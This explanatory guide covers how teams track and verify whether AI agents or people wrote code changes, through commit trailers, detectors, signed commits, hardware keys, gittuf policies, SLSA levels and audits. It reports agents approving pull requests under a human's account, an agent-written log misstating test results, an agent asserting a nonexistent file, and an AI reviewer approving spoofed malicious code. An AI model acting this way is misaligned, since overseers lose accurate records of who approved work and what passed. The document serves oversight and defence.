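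| How Git recorded the commit | Commits |
|---|---|
| Under an agent's account | 464 |
| Under a person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 |
| Under a person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 |
| Total | 2,778 |

Only 788 of the agents' commits, or 28%, were marked as an agent's, so treating unmarked commits as human would have misclassified the other 72%.

Early in the project, agents ran on the researchers' own machines and used the Git credentials already there, without adding trailers. The team set up separate accounts and trailers only later, but it doesn't seem to have been trying to hide anything. Agents also posted 782 code review replies under the researchers' accounts. Each of those replies would have broken the refund team's rule that only the named engineer may write messages posted under their name.

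The project is an extreme case because agents wrote everything, so every unmarked commit was misleading, but the cause is ordinary. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company's codebase where an engineer's agent also commits under the engineer's identity. Of 1,019 commits over four months, 293 (29%) had an AI trailer, but only two of the five developers used trailers. The company had also imported an earlier version, built with another AI agent, in a single commit of about 241,000 lines. `git blame` can trace lines unchanged since then only as far back as that import.

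Parreira, Sinha and colleagues found even fewer marks among students, with no coding-agent trailers in 23,065 commits from three years of a design course at Cornell Tech (*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, 2026). Yet 66% of the active repositories from 2025 named AI tools in their documentation. Some of those tools were parts of the devices the students were building, so the 66% isn't a measure of AI-written code.

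Most existing marks come from one product, Claude. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* looked at projects with agent instruction files and at least one AI-marked commit among their latest 100. In 88% of these, at least one mark was Claude's. Horikawa and colleagues excluded OpenAI's Codex from their study because they couldn't identify its commits by searching for accounts and trailers. A count of marked commits may therefore reflect which tools add marks more than how much code AI wrote.

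### Detecting agents without a record

A team could do without records if an agent's commits looked different from a person's. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source repositories, covering five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They removed commit trailers and other direct signs of an agent, trained several detectors on the remaining data, and tested them on repositories left out of the training data.

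The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, meaning it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit about 86% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

That sounds useful, but only 5.9% of the commits in the test were by agents. At that share, the best precision was 0.332, so about two-thirds of the commits the detector flagged were labelled human. Its recall was 0.497, which means it found about half of the agents' commits. For 1,000 commits, this works out as follows:

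| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an agent | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| By a person | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of people's commits. But there are 16 times as many of those as there are agents' commits, so the mistakes outnumber the correct flags. In general, if *π* is the share of commits by agents, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of people's commits that the detector wrongly flags, then:

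precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

With *r* = 0.497 and *f* = 0.063, precision would be 89% if agents made half of the commits, but only 7% if they made one in a hundred. A reserved file should be closer to the second case, since most engineers will follow the rule most of the time. As fewer agent commits reach the file, a larger share of the flags will be false positives.

Some of the 59 people in the table may have been flagged correctly. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI, so some of those commits may have come from agents. The true precision could be higher or lower than they measured.

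The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with people's commits of similar size and message length, the best detector's AUC fell to 0.600. An engineer could probably avoid detection by asking her agent to write short messages. If she pasted a chatbot's paragraph into the specification and wrote the message herself, the commit would contain little evidence for the detector to use.

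Detectors also performed poorly on agents that were not in their training data. The best one dropped to an AUC of 0.524 on Claude Code when trained only on the other four agents. Another detector's AUC on Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 in ten months and then recovered to 0.78, without any change to the detector. This was probably because Copilot's commits temporarily stopped following a familiar template.

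A detector can still help a team choose which commits to check. Of the 10 commits that one of the detectors scored highest out of 1,000, about three would be an agent's, compared with fewer than one on average if the 10 were picked at random. If a keeper has time to ask about only 10 commits, it makes sense to choose the highest-scoring ones.

Even the best detector, shown in the table above, would work very badly as a merge gate. It would block two human commits for every agent commit it stopped, and it would let half of the ag"commits through. An engineer it wrongly flagged would have no good way to prove that she wrote the text herself. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of a media player closed a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no trailers, and the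 available evidence didn't show who was right.

### Why developers disclose or hide AI use

Disclosure of AI use seems to depend heavily on the tool. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) analysed 14,300 commits whose messages matched searches for AI tools or related terms. Only 29.5% explicitly credited AI with some of the work. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, probably because Claude Code adds the credit by default, though developers who choose Claude might instead be more open.

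Open-source communities expect developers to be open about how they work, but developers may also worry that crediting AI will make others think less of their contribution. In Kraishan's data, commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the tone of the responses stayed neutral. A reviewer might consider this modest extra attention a benefit, but it gives busy developers a reason to leave the credit out.

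Some people may not know what to disclose, because after an hour of exchanging edits with an agent, an engineer may find it hard to say which ideas were hers. Norms are also changing. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025. The search found only commits that mentioned AI, so it can't measure how many developers hide their AI use completely. The data also cover only what developers did, so Kraishan's account of their motives is partly interpretation.

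Another view is that credit for AI belongs in a project's documentation, not in its commits. In the Cornell Tech course, students had to cite AI tools as they would cite a tutorial, and teaching assistants looked for these citations in each project's README, the introductory page of a repository. A sentence such as "I used Claude to help me tinker the code" is more informative than a co-author line, and it doesn't list a program alongside the human authors. A README can also credit help that never passed through a coding agent, such as a conversation about the design.

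The students' notes were often vague. Although 66% of the 2025 repositories named AI tools, only 42% credited a tool with specific work. Parreira and colleagues think such disclosure suits occasional, separate uses of AI but works badly when AI is involved throughout. They would rather ask students to explain their design decisions.

For a reserved file, documentation can't replace a record attached to the commit. If a README says the team uses Claude for programming, a merge gate can't use that to determine whether Claude wrote line 14 of `spec/refunds.md`. The refund team can describe its general use of AI in `AI_POLICY.md` and also keep commit trailers on to record individual changes.

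### Handling unmarked commits

A missing AI mark is not evidence that a person wrote a change. The refund team should treat the origin of an unmarked commit to `spec/refunds.md` as unknown, even if the commit comes from an engineer's account.

Horikawa and colleagues advise maintainers who need to know which commits came from agents to require disclosure, for instance with a trailer that continuous integration checks. The refund team could require this line on every commit that changes a human-written file:

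```
Written-by-hand: yes
```

The merge gate would then reject a commit if the line were missing or the record named an agent. An engineer who forgot the rule would get a reminder, and one who pasted in a model's paragraph would have to lie to get it merged. The line is still plain text, so an agent working under her account could add it too. She would need a cryptographic signature to tie the statement to her own key.

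## Signed commits and proof that a person acted

A signature can tie the line `Written-by-hand: yes` to an engineer's key, but it shows only that some person or program used her key on that commit. How strongly it is evidence that she signed the commit herself depends on where she keeps the key and what it takes to use it.

### Four identities on one change

A change can carry four identities, which are easy to confuse because they often show the same name:

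| Identity | What it is meant to show | Where it comes from | Does anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the change | Text supplied by the machine that made the commit | No |
| Committer | Who created the commit | Text supplied by the same machine | Not by default |
| Signer | Whose key signed the commit | A cryptographic signature | Yes, anyone with the public key can |
| Pusher | Whose account uploaded the commit | The login to the hosting service | Yes, the hosting service does |

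A commit's author and committer can differ for good reasons. Under LLVM's developer policy, an engineer who applies a colleague's patch should name the colleague as the author and herself as the committer, according to a forum thread called *Attributing a commit to a different author*.

Both fields are free text. Suppose one of the four refund engineers is called Priya. Anyone can create a commit in her name:

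```
git commit --author="Priya Shah <priya@shop.example>"
```

Changing the committer takes only one more setting. According to *Troubleshooting commits*, GitHub then links the commit to whichever account has a matching email address, so the forged commit appears on the site as Priya's.

When a commit has the wrong author's name, the cause is often an agent using its owner's Git settings rather than forgery. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes a pull request that was correctly labelled "Generated with Claude Code" in its description, although the commit history credited kody-w with 338 lines of code that kody-w had not written.

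Vanderbilt University's *Who's pushing the code* (2025) examined 12.5 million GitHub commits and found that GitHub treats impersonation the same way as normal collaboration, such as submitting code through a pull request. This makes deliberate impersonation hard to spot. Users became much more concerned once they saw a demonstration. Few of them signed their commits, partly because signing was inconvenient.

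An AI reviewer can make the problem worse if it trusts the name on a commit. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports a test by Manifold Security, a security company, in which a reviewer built on Claude approved malicious code because the commit carried a trusted developer's name and email address. Manifold had set the workflow to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends", so the test shows how badly such a rule can fail but doesn't measure how often AI reviewers trust names without being told to. The refund team should avoid any instruction like "approve changes by the keepers" unless the reviewer checks the signer or the pusher.

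### What a signature proves

To sign commits, an engineer needs a pair of keys. She uses the private key to make signatures and gives out the public key so that others can check them. A signed commit looks roughly like this inside Git:

```
tree 9c1f4e…
parent 41d07a…
author Priya Shah <priya@shop.example> 1796119200 +0000
committer Priya Shah <priya@shop.example> 1796119200 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN PGP SIGNATURE-----
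 …
 -----END PGP SIGNATURE-----

Refund delivery after separate returns

Written-by-hand: yes
```

The `tree` line identifies the contents of every file in the project, and the `parent` line identifies the previous commit. If *m* is everything in the commit except the signature, then signing and checking work like this:

*σ* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *σ*) = valid or invalid

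If somebody changes one digit in `tests/acceptance/`, the `tree` identifier changes, so *m* changes and the old signature is no longer valid for it. Rebasing the commit has the same effect because it gives the commit a new parent. Priya then has to sign again.

A valid signature therefore proves that a person or program used this private key to sign exactly this content, including the author's name and the message. It doesn't prove that a person was present, read the change or wrote it. The signature also covers the whole project, including hundreds of files that Priya may never have opened. A sign-off has a legal meaning, but it is plain text, so it offers none of this protection.

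Whoever checks a signature also has to know whose key it is. Git accepts several kinds of signature but has no way to distribute keys or decide which ones to trust. GitHub lets people register public keys with their accounts and shows a "Verified" badge on commits whose signatures match. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* lists what the badge doesn't prove, including that the key belongs to the right person and that nobody has stolen it. Four engineers who know each other can confirm whose key it is by exchanging public keys in person and running `git verify-commit` on their own machines.

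Ginesin (2026) points out in *Git Hash Chain Malleability* that GitHub never repeats the signature check, so a commit stays "Verified" even after its owner revokes the key. This is convenient after a routine change of laptop. But if the key is stolen, the team has to go through the commits made since the theft, because the badge doesn't distinguish the thief's commits from Priya's.

Ginesin's main finding is that the same signed content can have several commit identifiers. A commit's identifier depends partly on its signature, and the same signature can often take more than one valid form. In the common scheme ECDSA, for example, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *n* is the order of the curve, a public constant, then (*r*, *n* − *s*) is also a valid signature on the same content, and anyone can calculate it without the private key. The altered commit has the same files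 and message but a new identifier. Ginesin found other ways to do this for RSA, EdDSA and S/MIME signatures, and GitHub marked all the altered commits "Verified". Local checks detected only the S/MIME alteration.

Nobody can change the text of `spec/refunds.md` by copying a signed commit under a new identifier. The method also works cleanly only on the latest signed commit, because changing an older one breaks the signatures on every commit after it. But if the team blocks a bad commit by its identifier, somebody could push an identical copy with a different identifier, so the team should compare the files instead.

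### Where the engineer keeps her key

The same valid signature can mean quite different things:

| Key | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| A file on the engineer's machine | Some program with access to the file signed the commit |
| A hardware key that needs a touch each time | Somebody touched the device when a program asked for a signature |
| A key that belongs to an agent | Something with access to the agent's environment signed the commit |
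| GitHub's own key | GitHub created the commit at the request of an authorised account |

**A key file** is the usual choice and the weakest evidence that a person acted. Any program that runs under Priya's account can read the file or request a signature. If she has set Git to sign automatically, it also signs commits that an agent makes on her laptop. *Unsigned Commits* (2024), a blog post that advises developers not to sign at all, compares signing to having a machine that automatically signs every document on your desk. That comparison seems fair for automatic signing from a file. The signature makes an agent's commit look more trustworthy, even though no human did anything.

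**A hardware key** is a device that stores a private key and never releases it. *Laptops all have built-in security tokens these days* (2026) explains that a program can only send data to the device for signing, and that the owner must first do something physical, such as pressing a button when it flashes. Many laptops and phones now have such a device built in and ask for a fingerprint, which an agent can't provide.

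A touch is much better evidence than a key file, but people look for ways to avoid touches because rebasing a branch of 30 commits takes 30 of them. In its internal instructions, GitLab tells staff to set up a "cached" policy, because a touch for every commit is painful in a long rebase. The Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, gives an example in which one touch lasts 15 seconds. An agent that commits within those 15 seconds gets Priya's signature without another touch.

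A simple key also has no screen, so Priya knows that something is requesting a signature, but not what. *Touch-to-operate password-store with YubiKey 4*, an older post about protecting passwords with such a key, notes that a program could hijack the owner's touch to approve a different request from the one intended. This could also happen by accident if an agent and an engineer commit at about the same time.

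A touch also doesn't prove that she is at the computer where the work happens. SSH, the standard program for logging in to another machine, can pass signing requests back to the device she is carrying. An agent can then work on a computer in the office while she approves its commits by fingerprint from somewhere else. Each commit gets a valid, hardware-backed signature, even if she never opened a diff. She can also let unsigned commits pile up and sign them all later, one touch each.

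This arrangement protects the key well, and an unexpected fingerprint request can be a useful warning. But her fingerprint shows only that she approved a prompt, and each approval is weaker evidence the more prompts she gets in a day.

### Signing the merge

A team can make each touch more meaningful by asking for fewer of them:

1. Agents push unsigned commits to their own branches.
2. The main branch accepts only signed commits.
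3. An engineer reads the finished change, combines the agent's commits into one and signs it with a touch.

The agent can do all the routine work without interrupting anyone, but can't put its work on the main branch by itself. Priya signs one change instead of 30 intermediate steps, once there is a complete diff to read. The commits have to be combined into one because the rule would reject the agent's unsigned commits if they were merged separately.

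*Hot Keys and Hardware Keys for Agentic Workflows* recommends a version of this workflow in which a person clicks "Squash and merge" on GitHub's website. GitHub then creates the combined commit and signs it with its own key, which satisfies the rule without anyone touching a hardware key. This is convenient, and the click gives the person some reason to pause, but as proof that a person acted, it is only as reliable as the login. An agent with access to Priya's account could request the same merge and get the same signature.

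Merging on an engineer's own machine avoids this. According to GitHub, Enterprise Server 3.18, which companies run themselves, doesn't accept merges through the site into a branch that requires signatures, so an engineer has to merge locally and push the result.

A signed merge can make an agent's edit to a reserved file look like an engineer's. Suppose the agent has changed the expected refund in an acceptance test from £45 to £40. Once Priya combines the commits, that edit carries her signature, so it would pass a check that only engineers' keys have signed changes to `tests/acceptance/`. Her signature on a merge shows that she accepted the changes, which is enough for `src/` but not for files that people must write. This is another reason for engineers to commit their changes to human-written files separately.

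### Tying the touch to one approval

da Silva (2026), in *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows*, describes how the company Tempo dealt with the missing screen. Tempo wanted to know whether an authorised person had intended a specific action, since both agents and malware can use the login details on a laptop. Its system works like this:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request on GitHub, which still refuses to merge it.
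2. Tempo's server confirms that the approval applies to the latest commit, and sends a request to the reviewer's laptop.
3. The laptop shows the repository, the pull request and the commit, and asks for a fingerprint.
4. A chip in the laptop signs the approval. The server verifies the signature and tells GitHub that the required check has passed.

Several details make the fingerprint harder to misuse. Approval requests expire quickly, and each person can have only one open at a time, so nobody can confuse two prompts. The key stops working if somebody enrols a new fingerprint on the laptop, so an intruder can't use it by adding their own. However, the chip signs the number of the approval request rather than the commit, so the link between the two depends on the server's records.

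This is about as close as a team can get to proof that a person approved a particular change. Da Silva reports that the process is fast and has worked well for Tempo, but gives no figures on how often reviewers reject a prompt or confirm one without reading the code.

### Separate accounts and keys for agents

If an agent has its own account and key, the author, committer, signer and pusher records can all correctly identify the agent. This would have prevented most of the confusion in the Lean project that Lu and colleagues describe, where most of the agents' commits looked like the researchers' own.

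The agent's key can be an ordinary file in its container, since the agent is supposed to use it. Anyone who steals the key can do only what the agent was allowed to do. The engineers' keys should stay on devices that the container can't reach.

SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for software supply-chain security, defines trusted people and trusted automation separately. A "trusted person" is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A "trusted robot" is automation the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and no one acting alone may be able to influence its identity or code.

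A coding agent doesn't fit the definition of a trusted robot well. The standard's examples include Dependabot, which does little besides update the outside software a project uses. A single engineer can change what a coding agent does by rewording a prompt, without touching the agent's own code. The refund team would do better to treat its agents as contributors who may propose changes but never approve them.

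### What push attribution adds

GitHub has always checked who pushes, but it didn't show that information on commits. On 12 October 2026 it announced that it now permanently records which account pushed each commit and shows that account beside the author and committer. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) also introduces a rule called "Committer must match pusher", which blocks a push if the committer's email address isn't one of the pushing account's verified addresses.

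The rule works against an intruder with a minor account who wants a commit to look like a maintainer's. It does less for a reserved file:

| What happens | Does the rule block the push? |
|---|---|
| An agent's account pushes a commit that names Priya as committer | Yes |
| An agent's account pushes a commit that names the agent as committer and Priya as author | No |
| An agent on Priya's laptop pushes with her login and her Git settings | No |
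| Priya pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and pushes it | No |

In the second case, the rule doesn't check the author. Comparing the author with the pusher would block ordinary work, such as applying a colleague's patch. The new record still lets anyone investigating see that the agent's account pushed the commit. In the third case, the record is misleading because it names Priya's account, so agents need separate accounts first.

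When the feature was announced, only GitHub Enterprise customers who asked to join the preview could use it. A small team on a cheaper plan can get some of the same protection from signatures.

### A signed policy for each path

GitHub's push rules and code owners work as long as GitHub enforces them and nobody with administrator rights interferes. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder with one administrator's account could get around them by switching a rule off, making the forbidden change and switching the rule back on.

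Their alternative, gittuf, puts the rules inside the repository as a signed policy that lists which keys may change which paths. gittuf's design document says that it ignores the author and committer fields because people can forge them so easily. In the simplified notation of Yelgundhalli and colleagues, a policy for the refund service might be:

```
rootOfTrust:
  keys: {E1, E2, E3, E4}
  signers:
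    rootOfTrust: (2, {E1, E2, E3, E4})
    primary:     (2, {E1, E2, E3, E4})

ruleFile: primary
  keys: {E1, E2, E3, E4, A1}
  rules:
    main:   {git:refs/heads/main}
            -> (1, {E1, E2, E3, E4})
    spec:   {file:spec/*}
            -> (1, {E1, E2, E3, E4})
    tests:  {file:tests/acceptance/*}
            -> (1, {E1, E2, E3, E4})
    gates:  {file:.github/*, file:AI_POLICY.md}
            -> (1, {E1, E2, E3, E4})
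    code:   {file:src/*}
            -> (1, {E1, E2, E3, E4, A1})
```

`E1` to `E4` are the engineers' keys and `A1` is an agent's. The number before each list is how many of those keys must sign. The agent may sign changes to `src/`, but only engineers may sign changes to the specification or the acceptance tests, and an engineer has to put the agent's work on the main branch. Changing the policy takes two engineers, so no one person can add `A1` to the `spec` rule.

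gittuf also keeps a log in which each push adds a signed entry. Every engineer has a copy of the log and the policy, and can check one against the other. Suppose an administrator has switched off the push rule, and a commit signed with `A1` changes £45 to £40 in an acceptance test on the main branch. The next time an engineer downloads the latest changes, gittuf:

1. checks that nobody has removed or reordered earlier log entries
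2. finds the policy that was in force when the commit arrived
3. compares the commit with the one before it, and sees that `tests/acceptance/test_delivery.py` has changed
4. reports a violation, because `A1` isn't among the keys allowed for that path

The engineer can then restore the last valid version with a new commit. This also undoes any good changes made later on the same branch, so the team has to reapply them.

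The same record of past policies handles lost and replaced keys. If Priya gets a new laptop, her old signatures remain valid under the policy in force when she signed, and new ones need the new key.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues analyzed seven past attacks on code repositories, without re-enacting them, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against similar ones. They also measured gittuf's overhead on copies of two large projects. Storage grew by less than 4%. In Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, checking 30 path rules took 0.29 to 0.59 seconds per push on average. Overhead this small would hardly affect the refund service.

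The bigger drawback is that everybody has to use gittuf. Someone who pushes without it leaves no entry in the log, and gittuf still relies on the hosting service to decide who can push at all. The software is also young. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced gittuf's promotion from the "sandbox" stage to "incubating" within the Open Source Security Foundation in June 2025.

Other teams also check signatures on the server. The Tor Project's *Git* documentation describes repositories that check each update's signatures against a central file of keys and permissions before accepting it, so a break-in at the project's GitLab site isn't enough to change the code. A team of four that trusts its hosting service and its administrator probably doesn't need either system yet. Either would make more sense for a team whose reserved files protect a lot of money, or one that has to convince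 outsiders.

### What SLSA asks for

SLSA is mainly for convincing outsiders. Its source track has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the ones below:

| Level | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history, and record who changed what at the time of each change |
| 3 | Enforce the team's own rules continuously on protected branches |
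| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on those branches |

Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to a change, either as submitter and reviewer or as two reviewers. An agent isn't a trusted person, so if an agent's account opens a pull request and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has agreed. The refund team's current settings require just one approval, which would meet this part of level 4 for an engineer's pull request but not for an agent's. In the gittuf policy, the team would change the `main` rule from one key to two.

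Level 3 is more relevant to a reservation because a team can define its own property, such as `ORG_SOURCE_INTERNAL_SPEC_KEYS`, and have the hosting system certify it for each version of the code. The refund team could define it to mean that only engineers' keys had signed changes to `spec/`. If somebody switches the check off for an afternoon and changes are merged in the meantime, the claim has to start again from a later commit.

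### Signing in the refund service

The engineers can get most of the benefit without gittuf or SLSA:

- Each agent gets its own account and its own key.
- Each engineer gets a hardware key that needs a touch for every signature, with caching turned off.
- Engineers use these keys only for commits that change human-written files, so touches stay rare.
- The merge gate rejects a commit to those files unless a key on the engineers' list signed it. The list belongs in `.github/`, and the gate should read it from the main branch.
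- Pull requests for those files use an ordinary merge instead of a squash merge, so that the engineer's signed commit reaches the main branch intact.

In the earlier case, an agent runs on an engineer's laptop, under her login, and adds a gift-voucher rule to `spec/refunds.md`. If the engineer is Priya and the agent leaves no trailer, the push rule, the provenance check and "Committer must match pusher" all accept the commit.

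This time the commit also needs her signature. Her key starts to flash although she hasn't committed anything. Unless she touches the key, the commit stays unsigned and the merge gate rejects it. If she touches it out of habit, the agent's rule passes every check under her name. The control works because the flash is unusual, so the team shouldn't use the same keys for everyday commits to `src/`.

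### When a person signs a model's text

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot how the shop should treat expired vouchers. She likes the answer, pastes it into `spec/refunds.md`, adds `Written-by-hand: yes` and touches her key to sign the commit. The commit's author, committer, signer and pusher are all Priya. She was present, read the paragraph and meant to commit it, but the `Written-by-hand` line is false because the chatbot wrote the text.

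A better key would not help, because a key signs any text it is given. A stricter fingerprint reader would not help either, because it would only provide stronger evidence that Priya was there, which nobody doubts.

The signature does make her responsible for the statement. The line is part of the commit message she signed, so nobody can add or remove it without invalidating the signature. She would find it hard to claim that an agent had used her account without her knowledge.

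That holds only if she knew the line was there. A template or an agent could add it to every message, and a key without a screen would require the same touch either way. So the engineers should type the line themselves each time and keep it out of any template.

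## Exceptions, audits and signs of failure

A project's records can look correct even when nobody is following the rule. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found this at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, where he is technical lead. The company was preparing for an audit under SOC 2, a security standard, and had to explain who had approved each change. Its rule required passing tests and approval from somebody other than the author. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once under his own GitHub account.

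Between 28 September and 16 October 2026, while the team worked under this rule, his account approved 86 pull requests from his two engineers, and an agent session submitted all of the approvals. From 3 October, when the company stopped suspending the rule, 263 changes entered the main branch, excluding routine bot updates. For 71 of these (27%), the only approval was submitted by an agent. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried an agent's mark, but GitHub showed one person approving another's work.

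### How the Bashi audit worked

Manji first checked GitHub's records for whether someone other than the author had approved the exact version merged, and whether the required tests had passed on that version before the merge. Checking 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a script could repeat the check every week.

All 263 merges, including the 71, passed this check. Manji found the agents' part in them only by searching their saved session transcripts for commands that approve or merge pull requests. He matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, within ten minutes for direct commands and four hours for scripts that wait for tests. He checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand and found one wrong match. The search had to include the team's own scripts, because agents had used one for 57 of the 88 approval commands.

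The transcripts do not show who made each decision. Manji made some himself and told a session to pass them on, and he left others to sessions he had instructed to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so a person may have made the decision in some of the 71 merges.

He also had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he could not check the other 192 merges. One engineer reported having agents read the diff and draft the review, then checking their findings before posting it. A long, detailed review comment is therefore weak evidence that a person read the code closely.

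Manji's main remedies are to give agents their own accounts, count only people's approvals, and let only people change the protection settings. He also wants each human decision recorded through a channel that agents cannot use. For the refund service, a hardware key that needs a touch could provide that channel. Most of his checklist is untested, and three days after the study period agents were still using his account. The study covers one small company, and Manji chose which incidents to describe. However, the count of 71 comes from saved records rather than his memory.

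### Agent-written logs as evidence

At Bashi, agents helped write the change log. On 1 October, the log recorded that four merges had passed their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. A script had read a summary status instead of the result of the required test.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured how often an agent's statements about its own work are wrong. Claude had written all 21,000 lines of Extractor, a program that recovers data formats from Apple software, along with its tests and commits. Leith split Claude's replies to its user into separate statements, and two AI models checked about 3,900 of them against the code, the transcripts and later events. A person then checked 400 of the models' verdicts and mostly agreed.

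| What the agent's statement did | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Reported a single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| Explained how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosed the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposed a fix | 79.4% |

The last figure is low partly because it treats proposals the user rejected as inaccurate. Without those, it rises to 93.4%. With all proposals excluded, between one in five and one in four replies contained at least one error.

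In one case, the user could not find a file the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its own sandbox, then ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every earlier attempt to create it had failed.

These figures come from one project, but they suggest that auditors can use an agent's summary to decide where to look and should not use it to settle a question. If an agent writes an audit report with 20 factual statements, each 94.3% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole report has only about a 31% chance (0.943²⁰) of being correct.

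A raw record of the commands an agent ran is much better evidence than the agent's description of them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days by default, and both Manji and Leith lost some that way. The refund team should copy its transcripts to storage that agents can't change.

### How carefully people review AI-written changes

Practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 61% said they require more evidence for the AI-written ones. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

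Experiments that observe reviewers are less encouraging. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which the researchers had labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, up to 60% longer for complex code, but the length of their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment with 385 developers in which an AI label had no clear effect on whether people accepted a revision, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

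AI-written reviews may not help human reviewers much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which they increased the number of minor problems experts found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

Many changes by AI agents in public projects get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61%. People visibly took part in only 16%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. Somebody may also have read a change without commenting.

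*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Some of these merges may be harmless, since an engineer can read an agent's work before the agent opens the pull request. The data end in July 2025, when agents wrote far less code than they do now.

Reviewers seem to slow down when the stakes are obvious. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than their other pull requests and drew more than twice as many comments. A team might get similar care for reserved files by keeping the list of them short and explaining what each one protects.

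*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests and found that final authority to merge remained almost exclusively with humans. That finding depends on how the study classified accounts, and at Bashi an agent's approval looked exactly like Manji's.

### Four checks for the refund service

**Submit changes that the gates should reject.** An engineer opens a branch called `audit`, makes harmless edits and records what happens:

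| Test change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An agent's account adds a blank line to `spec/refunds.md` | GitHub rejects the push |
| An engineer pushes an unsigned edit to an acceptance test | The merge gate fails |
| An engineer signs an edit to the specification that carries an agent's trailer | The merge gate fails |
| An agent's account approves a pull request that changes `AGENTS.md` | GitHub still asks for a keeper |
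| Somebody adds a commit after a keeper has approved | GitHub cancels the approval |

She closes the pull requests afterwards, whatever the result. The team should repeat the tests every few months, and whenever it changes its plan, settings or agents. The other checks are for pasted text, which no gate can catch.

**Auditors can compare approvals with other records of the approver's activity.** For each approval of a reserved file, an auditor can search the agents' transcripts for a matching command and check whether the approver was at work. For example, an approval from Priya's account while she was on a flight needs an explanation. The auditor should not be the person whose approvals are under review. At Bashi they were the same person, which was a weakness.

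The auditor should also read what the reviewer wrote. One of Bashi's engineers approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer whose approval depends on a fix should request changes instead.

**An auditor can ask the named author to explain a rule without a chatbot or notes.** The auditor picks the rule at random within a week or two of its commit. For the `delivery` rule, the auditor could ask what a customer gets after returning a mug on Monday and a lamp on Friday, which alternative the team rejected, and who at the shop made the decision.

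One reviewer in the survey by Rahman and colleagues applies a similar standard to code, and won't start reviewing a mostly AI-generated change if "no human can explain or maintain it". A good answer shows that somebody understands the rule, which is one of the main reasons for reserving the file. It doesn't prove that the author wrote the text, since she could have studied a model's paragraph. People also forget what they wrote, so a poor answer doesn't prove that she pasted it.

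The auditor chooses merged changes at random and applies the second and third checks to each. Checking only suspicious changes may find more breaches, but it can't show how common breaches are.

### How many changes to sample

If a share *p* of all changes break the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95.1%. A sample of 58 falls just short of 95%. Rarer breaches need much larger samples:

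| Share of changes that break the rule | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Official guidance gives similar numbers. For a 5% rate and 95% confidence, HUD, the US housing department, tells auditors to sample at least 65 items from populations of more than 200.

The formula assumes a large population. If the team merged only 200 changes and 10 broke the rule, checking 51 would be enough. The *nAuditAttr* function in the R package PracTools calculates sample sizes for a given population size. If the refund team changes its reserved files only 40 times a year, it should check all 40. Sampling is more useful for approvals of changes to `src/`.

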